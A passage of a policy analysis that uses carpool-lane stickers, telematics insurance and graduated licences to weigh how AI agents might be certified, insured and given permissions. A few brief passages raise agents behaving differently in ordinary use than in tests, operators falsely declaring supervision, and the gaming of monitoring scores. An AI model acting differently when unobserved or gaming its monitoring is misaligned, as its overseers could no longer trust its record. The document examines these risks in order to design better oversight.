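The study uses a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a sudden jump when a policy starts. The first stickers became available around 20 August 2005. Slow changes, such as population growth, would not make traffic jump on that date, so the stickers are the most likely cause of any jump. The main data are hourly travel times from 2004 to 2007 on 17.5 miles of the westbound I-10 freeway into Los Angeles, adjusted for weather, petrol prices and traffic on a competing freeway.

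Travel time in the carpool lane rose by 9%, or 2.2 minutes, in the morning peak. Bento and colleagues found no similar jump at the same date in 2004 or 2006, or on weekends in 2005, so a seasonal cause is unlikely. The regular lanes showed no clear change, though those estimates are imprecise.

How much one more car delays others depends heavily on the hour. A hybrid that joins the carpool lane at 2 am delays nobody, but one that joins at 7 am every working day costs other people $4,500 a year in lost time. The lane is already so full at 7 am that an extra car slows every vehicle behind it, and those vehicles carry three people on average. The annual totals for the I-10 westbound at peak hours are as follows.

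| Effect of the stickers | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Delay to people in the carpool lane | −$3.99 million |
| Time saved by solo hybrid drivers | +$0.67 million |
| Relief for drivers elsewhere, at most | +$1.74 million |
| Cleaner air, if every hybrid was bought for the sticker | +$0.03 million |
| Pollution from extra trips | −$0.01 million |
| Total | −$1.55 million |

Carpoolers lost between $3 and $9 for every $1 that hybrid drivers gained. The low figure subtracts the possible relief for other drivers. The high figure leaves that relief out and assumes that carmakers captured a third of the hybrid drivers' gain through higher prices. Giving hybrid buyers $1 through a tax credit would have cost taxpayers about $1.40.

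Two thirds of the stickers went to hybrids already on the road, which also made the program a more expensive way to cut greenhouse gases. The cost would have been $124 a ton if every sticker had led to a hybrid sale, but it rises to $482 a ton when those stickers are left out.

Used-car prices give another measure of the stickers' value. A used hybrid with a sticker sold for more than the same hybrid without one, because the sticker stayed with the car. Shewmake and Jarvis put the average difference at $3,200, according to Bento and colleagues. At that price, the 85,000 stickers were worth about $270 million, and the state collected $680,000 for them. Shewmake and Jarvis (2014), in *Hybrid cars and HOV lanes*, conclude that the lane space was worth considerably more than the reduction in air pollution. They would sell the space to drivers of any vehicle and use the money to subsidise hybrids.

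An earlier version, *Hybrid Cars and HOV Lanes* (2009), estimated that the amount drivers would pay for a sticker fell from about $6,100 in March 2007 to $600 in June 2009. The scheme was then due to end in January 2011, so a sticker bought in 2009 had about 40% as many months left as one bought in 2007. That alone should have reduced the price to around $2,500. Each month of access must also have become less valuable, perhaps because traffic was lighter in the recession.

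Together, the sales and traffic studies suggest that carpool-lane access led to the most electric car sales where commutes were long and congested, which is also where an extra car in the lane delays the most people. A grantor cannot easily keep the incentive and avoid these delays, because drivers value the lane as a way to escape congestion.

### Why ending the privilege may have slowed everyone

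California removed hybrids from its carpool lanes on 1 July 2011. Jang and Cassidy (2011), in *Dual Influences on Vehicle Speeds in Special-Use Lanes and Policy Implications*, found that traffic then slowed in both the regular lanes and the carpool lane on a four-mile stretch of the I-880 in Hayward, near San Francisco. The carpool lane slowed by 15% even though hybrids no longer used it, according to Automotive Fleet's *Study: End of Hybrid Access to Carpool Lanes Slows Traffic Overall* (2011).

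They attribute slowdowns in a carpool lane to the number of cars in it and the speed of the lane beside it. Drivers are reluctant to pass stationary traffic at full speed, and cars that change lanes have to slow down or speed up. On every day and at every Bay Area site in the study, the regular lanes slowed first and the carpool lane followed.

The hybrids and other low-emission cars affected by the change made up only about 1.2% of traffic on the Hayward stretch. But once more cars arrive at a bottleneck than it can let through, each extra car lengthens the queue, and the queue lasts until the rush ends. In Jang and Cassidy's simulation, moving that 1.2% into the regular lanes increased people's total travel time by 12%. The carpool lane got slower even when the simulation assumed that half of the displaced drivers stopped using the road.

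Location is one reason for the disagreement with Bento and colleagues. The I-10 carpool lane was crowded in the morning peak, so each added car significantly slowed the others. The Hayward lane was often slow but rarely full. It had too many cars in only 5% of readings, so hybrids could use the remaining space with little effect on other drivers.

The studies also differ on whether other drivers fill the space that hybrids leave in the regular lanes. In Los Angeles, congestion in those lanes did not ease when hybrids left, which suggests that drivers from other roads or other times of day took the space. If so, the stickers harmed carpoolers without helping anyone in the regular lanes for long. The Hayward simulation does not include these additional drivers, so every hybrid that moves to the carpool lane shortens the queue in the regular lanes.

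Bento and colleagues also studied the end of the scheme in Los Angeles. Their estimates imply that the number of vehicles in the carpool lanes fell by about 7%, and they found no change in the regular lanes. But the number of cars passing a bottleneck can stay level while the queue behind it grows, so these counts do not rule out a slowdown like Hayward's.

The Los Angeles evidence is stronger than Jang and Cassidy's real-world test, which compares June with July on four miles of one road. Traffic can change between those months for many reasons. Their mechanism is still plausible, and the two results are compatible. Letting more cars into a carpool lane can help everyone when the lane has spare room, but it takes space from the people already there when the lane is full.

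A sticker gives the same access at 2 am and at 7 am, whereas a toll can vary by time of day. Bento and colleagues estimate that a peak-hour toll on the I-10 should be about 45 cents a mile to reflect the delay each car causes. A hybrid's lower emissions would justify a discount of only 0.7 cents.

The Bay Area's carpool lanes became more crowded as the scheme went on. Under federal rules, a carpool lane is "degraded" if it fails to keep moving at 45 miles per hour for at least 90% of its operating time. The length of degraded lane grew by 34% between 2013 and 2016, according to the Metropolitan Transportation Commission. Clean cars were one possible cause, as more than 260,000 drivers in the state had stickers by then, and drivers using the lanes illegally were another. Jang and Cassidy's findings are a reason for caution about blaming either, since a carpool lane can fall below 45 miles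 per hour just because the lane next to it is jammed.

### Passengers who are not there

In 2016, observers on overpasses at 83 places in the Bay Area counted the people in passing cars. In the carpool lanes, 24% of vehicles in the morning and 19% in the evening lacked the required passengers, according to CBS News' *Study Confirms Carpool Lane Cheating Rampant In Bay Area*. Highway patrol officers told CBS that some drivers had put dummies in child seats and that some pregnant women had claimed to count as two people.

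CBS News' *Why Are So Many Drivers Cheating In The Carpool Lane* describes a rougher count. A television crew filmed a carpool lane near Sacramento for 20 minutes and saw no front-seat passenger in 198 of 459 vehicles, a "potential" violation rate of 43%. This method wrongly counts a parent with a child in the back seat as a violator, but the rate is still well above the state's goal of at most 10%.

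Minnesota's figures are for express toll lanes, where a violator has neither a passenger nor a working toll tag. Axios' *In Minnesota's express toll lanes, scofflaws nearly outnumber E-ZPasses* (2026) reports that the state transport department, MnDOT, put the violation rate at 29% for the 2024 financial year. MnDOT's *Enforcement* page now gives 41%. *Almost Half of Twin Cities Drivers Are Using Express Lanes Without Paying*, on the motoring site Guessing Headlights, attributes a figure of 46% for October to December 2025 to MnDOT and says the rate was 16% in 2021.

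The head of the enforcement team told CBS News that the typical violator has no tag, and that only a small percentage falsely switch their tag to the free carpool setting. A car without a tag might be a legal carpool, so an electronic reader cannot identify these violators and a trooper has to look inside the car.

Troopers catch very few violators. In 2024 an estimated 11,000 drivers used the Minnesota lanes illegally each day, and patrols gave citations or warnings for toll violations to about 3,000 drivers all year. Over 250 working days, that is roughly one violation in 900. The fine is at most $300, so even if every driver caught had paid the maximum, the average penalty would have been about 33 cents a trip, less than the average toll of $1.14. One driver told Axios that when a trooper asked why he had no pass, he said he hadn't thought he would get caught.

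More patrols would help only slowly, because officers spend much of their time on other offences. In the last quarter of 2023, the highway patrol spent 763 hours on the Bay Area's I-680 express lanes and dealt with 914 drivers, according to the Bay Area Infrastructure Financing Authority's *Q4 2023 BAIFA Express Lanes Performance Report* (2024). Only 29% of those contacts, or about one every three hours, concerned carpool occupancy.

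The Bay Area already uses cameras to bill drivers without a valid tag, but a number plate does not show how many people are in the car. On the toll lanes of Highway 101, 46% of drivers declared two passengers, which made the trip free. "Is everybody telling the truth? We're not sure," an official said in Cartwright's *Cheating brazen in new toll lanes*. Minnesota is studying cameras that detect passengers, but a consultant's report warned that they would be expensive and could face legal challenges and privacy objections.

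### Twenty years of extensions

The hybrid scheme was originally due to end on 31 December 2008, but an organised group of hybrid drivers lobbied for extensions, and the stickers stayed valid until mid-2011. The gains and losses help explain why the drivers succeeded. On the I-10 westbound, about 900 hybrid drivers gained up to $743 a year each, while nearly 22,000 carpoolers lost an average of $176. The carpoolers lost far more in total, but each had less reason to lobby, and few could have known that the stickers had added two minutes to their journey.

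Six months after hybrids lost access to the carpool lanes, California opened them to plug-in hybrids with 40,000 new stickers. It raised that limit several times and abolished it in 2016. Fully electric cars had never had a limit. When legislators considered another extension, the Bay Area's transport commission asked them to include money or staff for enforcement in the bill, rather than to end the privilege.

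California had to end the scheme when the federal authority behind it expired on 30 September 2025. Withdrawing the privilege in the toll lanes was technically simple because clean-car tags automatically became ordinary ones. Avis and colleagues note that the end of the scheme will let researchers measure how much the privilege still mattered to buyers.

An end date therefore worked better than a power to revoke, but only when the drivers who benefited could not get it postponed. California's experience also suggests offering a privilege to new applicants first, since giving it to existing owners created the largest windfall and a group ready to lobby to keep it. The drawback is that people who acted early, without a reward, get nothing.

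### How far the comparison reaches

Some privileges for AI systems would also use a shared resource. If certified agents received priority on a website's servers or faster answers from human reviewers, each new holder would slow the others. The reward would shrink as more developers earned it, and uncertified users would wait longer. A grantor could limit the number of holders or charge more at busy times, as toll lanes do. Other privileges, such as a coding agent's permission to merge its own code or protection from lawsuits, do not lose value when others have them too.

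The occupancy rule shows the risk of relying on a condition that an agent's operator declares with each use, such as a statement that a person is supervising. The operator gains by declaring it every time, and the website cannot see whether it is true. A signed request, like a toll tag, identifies only the account. Reliable logs would help more because an auditor could check past declarations against them, whereas nobody can establish afterward who was in a car.

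The clean-car sticker is a poorer guide to granting AI privileges. One check per car model is enough because cars of the same model are nearly identical and stay that way, whereas an AI agent changes when it gains a new tool. A hybrid also pollutes no more per mile in the carpool lane than in any other lane, but wider permissions let an AI system do new things, including harmful ones.

Cheating would also do more harm on a website that let agents handle customers' money than it does in a carpool lane. Minnesota's express lanes still save drivers up to ten minutes at peak times, even though nearly half the vehicles in them may be there illegally. The website could not tolerate anything close to that rate of cheating.

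## Insurance discounts for monitored drivers and insured AI

Telematics insurance depends on how the customer drives, unlike a clean-car sticker, which depends on how the carmaker built the car. A device plugged into the car or an app on the driver's phone records the driving, and the insurer uses the record to calculate a score that changes the premium. The record can include mileage, speed, location, hard braking, phone use, left turns and the time of day, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2021).

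A discount is money rather than a permission, so it falls just outside the definition of a safety privilege, but it likewise rewards demonstrated safety. Insurers record every customer's accident claims, so researchers can see whether the discount made people safer as well as whether it improved their driving scores.

### Safer driving or safer drivers

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) uses a large American insurer's records on more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. The insurer offered monitoring only to new customers, and only during their first six-month policy. Customers who accepted got an average of 4.6% off that policy and drove with a monitoring device for 100 to 150 days. They knew the insurer tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, but not how it used these to set the discount. At renewal, the average monitored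 driver got a further 7% off, and the discount carried over to later policies. A few drivers with bad scores paid more.

Drivers had the device only during their first policy, so Jin and Vasserman could compare the same drivers with and without it. A careful person is careful in both periods, so selection cannot explain a change in claims between them. Claims might have changed anyway, because of the weather, for example, so they subtracted the change among unmonitored customers.

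The average driver makes about 0.05 liability claims (claims for harm to other people or their property) in six months, or one in ten years. During the first policy, monitored drivers made 0.014 fewer claims than unmonitored drivers of similar age, record, car and so on. After monitoring ended, their claims rose by 0.009 relative to the unmonitored group. This rise is the incentive effect, which accounts for 64% of the original gap. The 0.005 that persisted is the selection effect.

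A fall of 0.009 means 23% fewer claims, but devices were in use for an average of only 142 days. Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full six months of monitoring would make the same driver about 30% safer. In later periods, when no devices were in use, claims in the two groups changed in parallel, which supports the comparison.

The 64% applies only while the device is in the car. By these figures, a monitored driver who stays with the insurer for three years makes about 0.039 fewer claims than an unmonitored one. That is 0.014 fewer in the first six months and 0.005 fewer in each of the next five six-month periods. The incentive accounts for only 0.009 of the total reduction, or 23%, but the driver keeps the discount for all three years.

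A government that paid for safety on these terms would mostly be rewarding drivers who would have been safe anyway. This matters less to an insurer, which also profits from learning which customers are cheap to cover. The score identifies those customers well. Drivers whose scores were one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims in the next period, when they no longer had the device. The best-scoring fifth made 60% fewer claims than customers who had declined monitoring, and the worst-scoring fifth made 40% more.

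A test can rank people correctly even if they all behave unusually well while taking it, but its results will overstate how well they behave afterwards. If monitoring cuts a driver's claims by 30%, claims will rise by 43% from that lower level when the driver returns to normal. A grantor could accept this error when picking the safest of several AI agents, but not when deciding whether an agent is safe enough to work without a human reviewer.

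The 30% figure also comes from drivers who volunteered to be monitored. Jin and Vasserman warn that people who declined monitoring may be less able to change how they drive, so requiring everyone to take part would probably achieve less per driver. They also cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of knowing that someone is watching.

### Evidence from braking and fatal accidents

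*Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2019) studied customers of a major American insurer who were monitored for up to 26 weeks. Hard braking fell by an average of 21% over six months, but people did not drive less. In an earlier version, *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (2017), drivers improved more in states with higher premiums, where a percentage discount is worth more. Drivers in every state got the same feedback, which suggests that money had some effect of its own. But the device was already in the car in the first week, so the study has no data on how these people drove before they joined.

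Reimers and Shiller (2018), in *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*, studied statewide fatal accidents as insurers introduced telematics at different times. Each additional insurer offering it was associated with 1.6% fewer vehicles in fatal accidents. To rule out local causes such as better road lighting, they also considered where each accident happened and where the car was registered. Telematics could prevent accidents involving Alabama cars in Texas, whereas better lighting in Alabama should not. The effect remained in this test.

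The size of the effect is hard to believe, though. The average state had 2.88 programmes by 2014, which implies 4.6% fewer vehicles in fatal accidents. Surveys suggested that about 9% of drivers had enrolled, so Reimers and Shiller infer that enrolment halved a driver's risk. But Jin and Vasserman cite a consultancy's estimate that monitoring had under 4% of the market that year. At that share, even eliminating all fatal accidents among enrolled drivers might not produce a 4.6% drop. Jin and Vasserman also report that the start dates in Reimers and Shiller's later work were up to four years too early for the insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied. The direction of the result is plausible, and the published version, *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance* (2019), still reports a meaningful effect on fatal accidents. Jin and Vasserman's 30% is the safer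 estimate.

### Who gets the benefit

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the monitoring programme was worth $13.30 a year per driver, averaged over everyone in their simulated market, or 1.7% of the premium. Customers gained $11.60 and the insurer gained $7.90. Rival insurers lost $6.20 because the programme drew away some of their safest customers. About 64% of the total gain came from safer driving during monitoring. The claims comparison also gave a figure of 64%, but this is a coincidence.

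The gain is small partly because few people take part. In the three states that Jin and Vasserman used for these estimates, only about 15% of eligible customers chose and completed monitoring. The average customer would need to expect a gain of $93 to accept monitoring, whether because of privacy, inconvenience or the effort of driving carefully. The joining discount and the average renewal discount together come to only about $44 in the first year, based on the average six-month liability premium of $380. Safer drivers disliked monitoring less, which strengthened the selection effect.

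Customers who refused monitoring did not pay more, whereas carpoolers did lose time to solo hybrid drivers. Some state regulators opposed price increases, and a large surcharge would have sent customers to rival insurers. But if most safe drivers had joined, those outside the programme would have been a riskier group, and the insurer would have had a stronger reason to raise their prices.

The insurer also doesn't have to pass on everything it saves. In a 2014 filing, Progressive, the insurer that pioneered telematics in most states, reported paying out 30.7% of premiums in claims for its best-scoring drivers. The industry average was 63.6%, according to Reimers and Shiller. If Progressive had priced these drivers' policies at the average ratio, they would have paid less than half as much. The first insurer to offer telematics in a state raised its profits by about 14%, but competition shrank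 the gain to under 1% after three or four rivals followed. If only one insurer recognised a certificate for AI agents, it could keep much of the reward meant for developers, which would give them less reason to make their agents safe.

### When the reward stops

The drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study made more claims after the device was removed, even though they kept their discounts. A test found no evidence that they had learned lasting habits from it. Reimers and Shiller found a similar pattern across states, where the fall in fatal accidents was largest in the first few years of a programme and undetectable after three.

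Randomised trials can show which part of a programme matters. Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, randomly assigned 2,020 Progressive customers to six groups for seven weeks. The insurer's app measured how long they handled their phones while driving. One group received nothing, and the table compares the other five groups with it.

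| What drivers received | Change in phone use (seconds per hour of driving) | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly comparison with similar drivers | −22 | No |
| Up to $50 at the end | −18 | No |
| Up to $50 at the end, plus the comparison | −38 | Yes |
| Up to $7.15 a week, presented as money to lose, plus the comparison | −56 | Yes |
| Up to $14.29 a week, presented the same way, plus the comparison | −42 | Yes |

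Delgado and colleagues designed the plain $50 payment to resemble an ordinary telematics discount, but it had no detectable effect on phone use by itself. Combined with the weekly comparison, it cut phone use by about 15%. Weekly payments cut it by 21%, and doubling them brought no further improvement. The differences among the rewarded groups were small enough to be due to chance, so the trial does not prove that weekly payments are better. The results suggest that a privilege might work better if developers also received regular reports on how their agents compared with others.

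To earn any money, drivers had to use their phones less than the typical similar customer. Those who started somewhat above the median cut their use most, by up to 157 seconds an hour. The heaviest quarter of users did not cut theirs, perhaps because the target was too hard to meet. This fits the car-tax evidence that a threshold mainly affects those close to it. Similarly, AI developers furthest below a standard may be the least likely to respond to a reward for meeting it.

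After the payments and messages stopped, no group differed detectably from the control group. The app kept recording for another 40 days on average, so recording alone was not enough to keep phone use down.

A second trial, *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving* (Ebert, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), had a better result. It recruited 1,653 Progressive customers who handled their phones for at least two minutes per hour of driving. One group got a phone mount, tips for hands-free use, a commitment exercise, weekly goals and a competition, and cut its handheld use by 20.5%. Another group got the same package plus money and cut its use by 27.6%. Both reductions lasted through the 25 to 65 days of follow-up. The mount may have helped them last, since it stays in the car after the competition ends, but drivers also knew throughout that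 the insurer was monitoring them.

An AI developer that earns a privilege by building an automatic block on dangerous actions will probably leave the block in place after the check, but one that earns it by assigning extra staff to watch the agent can reassign them the next day. A certifier could therefore give more credit to changes that are hard to reverse, or keep checking for as long as the privilege lasts.

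In Reimers and Shiller's model, an insurer does best to monitor permanently if careful driving costs the driver less than the accidents it prevents. If it costs more, the insurer should monitor for one period to find the safe drivers and then stop. Reimers and Shiller think insurers may monitor too little, because the model leaves out accident costs that neither the driver nor the insurer bears. Insurers could also monitor AI agents too little when the harm falls mostly on people other than the users.

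### Good scores without good driving

Hard braking predicts accidents. According to Reimers and Shiller, Progressive found that drivers who braked hard more than eight times in 500 miles were 73% more likely to have an accident. But reducing hard braking may not prevent accidents to the same degree, because drivers can avoid braking hard by going through yellow lights as well as by leaving more room to the car ahead.

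Tesla used a driving score to grant a permission, which makes its scheme a safety privilege in the full sense. In 2021 it began offering a test version of its self-driving software to customers who kept a high score for a week. According to *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*, the score counted hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, collision warnings and times when the car switched off its driver assistance because the driver was not paying attention.

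Tesla's Safety Score left out some obvious dangers. InsideEVs' *Tesla safety score needs work* describes a test drive in which the driver lost no points for speeding, ignoring red lights or failing to signal. A Tesla owner wrote in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Safety Score Algorithm Is Extremely Sensitive* that the score made people very attentive but encouraged them to run yellow lights and drive through crosswalks. These are anecdotes, but according to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, the formula now excludes hard braking when a car with recent hardware detects a yellow light. If the car doesn't detect the light, the braking still counts against the driver.

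It also matters who writes the standard. Tesla's current *Safety Score* formula gives every mile driven with its own self-driving software a perfect 100. A customer who scores 80 when driving manually and uses the software for half of all miles therefore gets 90 without driving any better. An AI company that wrote its own standard could similarly award points for using its own products.

Phone apps are easier to fool than devices fixed to a car. Insurance Times' *Telematics provides several ways to catch out unscrupulous claimants* points out that a customer could record a bus journey as his own driving, or leave the phone in a more careful relative's car. In the trial by Delgado and colleagues, drivers could remove their phone use from the record by relabelling a trip as one they had taken as a passenger. The same three groups still showed a clear improvement when the researchers ignored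 the drivers' changes, so relabelling does not explain the results.

Drivers can also avoid a bad score by leaving the monitoring program early. At the insurer Jin and Vasserman studied, 27% of drivers who started monitoring did not finish. Almost all of them quit during a two-month grace period, when the insurer told them what discount to expect and charged nothing for leaving. The drivers who quit had claims only 4% below those of customers who had never joined. Quitting is allowed, but it makes the drivers who finish look safer as a group. A certifier of AI agents could prevent the same effect by publishing withdrawn applications along with completed ones.

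Claims also fell at that insurer, so any gaming did not cancel the benefit. Keeping the formula secret may have helped, since drivers who don't know how much each habit counts have more reason to drive well in general. The phone-use trials provide no similar evidence of a benefit, because Delgado and colleagues had no crash data and hard braking did not change in any group. The *FEEDBACK trial*, planned as the largest of its kind, was designed to measure crashes.

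### Pricing cover for AI agents

AIUC, the start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, relies on technical tests. An insurer could also use an agent's logs, which are the closest equivalent to a telematics device. These logs can record each action the agent takes, how often a person overrules it and how often a safeguard blocks it.

Continuous monitoring should be easier for AI agents than for drivers. Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring costs the insurer $35 per driver, and drivers also dislike being watched. A company that already keeps logs for its own engineers could share them cheaply, although they may contain its customers' confidential information. The insurer could then adjust the premium whenever the agent's record changed, instead of granting a permanent discount after one good period. Continuous monitoring would also help if the agent behaved differently in ordinary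 use than in tests.

AI agents' logs are harder to interpret than driving scores, which car insurers can check against many thousands of claims. There appears to be no comparable public record of insured losses from AI agents, and AIUC's standard is still new, so insurers have had little time to find out whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

A hypothetical example shows how much claims data insurers would need. Suppose 5% of companies using uncertified agents make a claim each year, and certification reduces this to 3.5%, the same 30% improvement that monitoring produced in drivers. With 100 companies in each group, an insurer would expect 5 claims from the uncertified group and 3 or 4 from the certified group, a difference that could easily be chance. It would need nearly 3,000 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Even then, it would have to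 rule out a selection effect, for example by comparing the same companies before and after certification.

Within a few years, insurers could collect enough claims data to price common errors, such as an agent promising a refund that its company does not owe. They could then charge lower premiums for safer agents, roughly as they do for safer drivers. However, a new model could make those premiums inaccurate, because claims from last year's agent may be of little use in predicting claims from this year's.

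### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose a mutual insurer for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. The companies would own the insurer, and their premiums would pay for one another's losses. Trout, Kvist and Dattani argue that ordinary lawsuits will not control the risks, because courts are slow and poorly equipped for such cases, and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. With the companies' own money at stake, the mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Kvist and Dattani co-founded AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in insurance playing this role.

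A mutual would have some advantages over an outside insurer. Its members understand the technology, and an engineer from a rival company may notice a weakness that an ordinary auditor would miss. In Jin and Vasserman's simulations, a car insurer forced to share its monitoring data with rivals collected less, because it could no longer profit from knowing more than they did. A mutual could ease this problem because its members would own the data together, though they might still hesitate to show competitors their failures.

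Pooling losses also weakens each member's reason to be careful. If five equal members share a $1 billion loss, the company that caused it pays $200 million instead of the full amount. The other four also pay $200 million each, which gives them a strong reason to inspect that company beforehand. The arrangement improves safety only if they can act on what they find, by charging the risky member more or making it change its practices.

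The mutual could revoke a company's membership by expelling it, but this would be awkward because, with so few members, losing one would remove a large share of the premiums. A company that could legally operate without insurance might also leave before the others expelled it. Membership would matter more if governments or large customers required cover, or if it came with legal protection such as a safe harbour. But then the members could use their standards to keep out new competitors. They could also agree on lenient standards, since strict ones would cost all of them money.

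### Why rare disasters are harder to price

An insurer with 100,000 typical drivers can expect about 10,000 liability claims a year. If accidents are independent, chance will usually change the number of claims by only 1% or so, and the insurer will soon notice if its prices are wrong. Even in car insurance, the size of claims is much harder to predict than their number. The average driver in Jin and Vasserman's data cost $164 in liability claims every six months, but one cost more than $513,000. The amounts were so erratic that Jin and Vasserman measured safety mainly by counting claims.

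A mutual insurer for AI developers might have no claims to count. Suppose it has five members, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance that all five go ten years without a disaster is about 61%. If each member's annual risk were only 1 in 1,000, that chance would be about 95%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore barely help the mutual tell the two risks apart, although the fair premium is ten times higher for the larger one. The mutual could end up giving a company a large discount for safety that nobody had been able to observe.

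AI failures may also happen together. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of a claim each year, their insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If they all use agents built on the same model, a single flaw could produce 1,000 claims at once. If that happened once in a hundred years, the average annual cost would be the same, but an insurer with reserves for 20 claims would fail, leaving most of its customers without the cover they had paid for.

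Because claims are scarce, car insurers use telematics to count more frequent warning signs, such as hard braking. An AI insurer could similarly count blocked actions, attempts to exceed permissions and small failures caught in time. Car insurers can trust these signs because they have checked them against accidents. An AI insurer could check its signs against everyday errors, but it would have to assume that the same signs predict disasters. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, the agents most capable of causing a disaster made the fewest everyday mistakes.

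Limits on cover weaken the incentive further. An insurer with a $100,000 limit pays the same for an accident that does $100,000 of damage as for one that does $10 million. A mutual with $5 billion to pay claims would lose no more from a $500 billion disaster than from a $5 billion one, so its premiums would give members no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

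## Graduated licences for new drivers

Graduated driver licensing gives new drivers their full rights in stages. Drivers earn permission to drive in more dangerous conditions mostly by waiting. Florida started the first modern American programme in 1996, and every state had some version by 2011.

*Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (Masten, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) describes three stages. A learner may drive only with a licensed adult in the car. An intermediate driver may drive unsupervised, but not late at night or with more than a set number of young passengers. A full licence removes these limits. In California, for example, a 16-year-old must hold a learner's permit for six months and complete 50 hours of supervised practice before driving unsupervised. For the next year, or until turning 18, the driver may not carry passengers under 20 or drive between 11 pm and 5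 am.

New drivers take a road test before driving alone, but in most American states the remaining restrictions end after a fixed period or at age 18, without another test. Some states also require a record free of crashes and convictions, a rule called contingent advancement. In the 2000s and early 2010s, New South Wales, in Australia, required drivers to pass a computer test on spotting hazards after a year of restricted driving. Teenagers cannot fake the months of waiting, but in many American states parents certify the practice hours, so a family could easily invent them.

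Graduated licensing is weak evidence about whether people become safer in order to earn a privilege, but better evidence about the effects of temporarily withholding dangerous permissions.

### Fewer deaths at 16, more at 18

Masten, Foss and Marshall studied fatal crashes in every American state from 1986 to 2007, according to JAMA's summary, *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011). The stronger graduated licensing programmes limited both night driving and passengers. *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (2011), from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, reports that 16-year-old drivers had 26% fewer fatal crashes under these programmes than under no programme, but 18-year-olds had 12% more. Across all programmes since 1996, the study estimated 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-olds and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds,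 so the increase offset about four-fifths of the decrease.

In the study, the stronger programmes' overall effect on drivers aged 16 to 19 was indistinguishable from zero. The dissertation behind it, Masten's *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (2011), attributes 470 fewer fatal crash involvements over 12 years to three-stage programmes. This total is more favourable apparently because it includes an uncertain improvement among 17-year-olds.

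These estimates rely on differences in when states introduced their programmes. Suppose fatal crashes among 16-year-olds fall from 100 to 70 a year in a state that introduces the stages, and from 100 to 90 in a state that does not. Judging by the second state, the first would have had about 90 anyway, so the stages are estimated to have prevented 20. Masten also adjusted for adult drivers' crashes and for other road laws.

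The comparison fails if something else that affects only teenagers changes in the same state at the same time, such as parents becoming stricter after a widely reported crash. State totals also mix 18-year-olds who went through the stages with those who avoided them, so they cannot show which group had the extra crashes. Randomised trials would be more reliable, but *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of research reviews, found that the reviews of graduated licensing relied on observational studies.

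The benefit to the youngest drivers is much less disputed than the harm at 18. Three studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that the programmes reduced fatal crashes among drivers aged 16 and 17 by 8% to 14% (NIH, *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes*, 2011). The researchers compared these teenagers with drivers aged 21 to 25, so their figures do not measure the effect on 18-year-olds.

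### Why crashes may have risen at 18

Chance is a possible but not especially convincing explanation for the rise at 18, because two other studies, one national and one in California, also found more fatal crashes among older teenagers. But *Graduated driver licensing and teen traffic fatalities* (Dee, Grabowski and Morrisey, 2005) used data from 1992 to 2002 and found no sign that higher risks among older teenagers offset the benefit. Masten and colleagues' 2015 review pooled 14 studies and found 16% fewer crashes at 16, 11% fewer at 17 and no reliable change at 18 or 19. However, the only estimate for 18-year-olds that covered many states was a rise of about 11%, and it probably came from the 2011 study itself.

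Teenagers may also wait until the rules no longer apply. In Ohio, applicants under 18 need six months with a permit, 50 hours of practice and professional lessons, while those 18 or over need none of these. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed about 123,000 new drivers there for a year. Those licensed at 18 had 180 crashes per 1,000 drivers, the highest rate of any age group under 25, compared with 130 for those licensed at 16.

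Some of that gap is a selection effect, because people from poorer areas tend to start later and crash more. After adjusting for neighbourhood income and education, test results, and time with a permit, Walshe and colleagues still found 19% fewer crashes among those who started at 16. However, the younger drivers also had to obey limits on risky driving, so the gap does not prove that they had better skills.

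Foss, Masten and Martell (2014), in *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure*, compared people who got their licences before and after graduated licensing began in California and North Carolina. Among those licensed at 18, the overall crash rate did not rise in either state. The evidence on serious crashes is less clear. Under California's new system, people licensed at 18 had the highest rate of injury crashes of any age group in their first six months. In North Carolina, a new accident form changed how police recorded injuries, which made the injury comparison unreliable.

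Waiting could still explain a rise in crashes at 18 when the crash rate among people who start at that age is stable, because there may be more of them. In Foss and colleagues' data, the share of 16- to 18-year-old beginners who started at 18 rose from 26% to 35% in California and from 12% to 21% in North Carolina. About 21% of the North Carolina drivers who started at 18 crashed within a year. Those who had started at 16 were in their third year by then, and about 11% of those who had not yet crashed did so that year. Crashes at 18 will therefore rise if beginners replace experienced drivers.

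It is unclear how much of this shift the rules caused. Immigration may have added older beginners in North Carolina, and Foss and colleagues cite other research that found no notable increase in licensing at 18. They also cite a survey by Tefft, Williams and Grabowski (2014), in which young people rarely named the rules as a reason for waiting.

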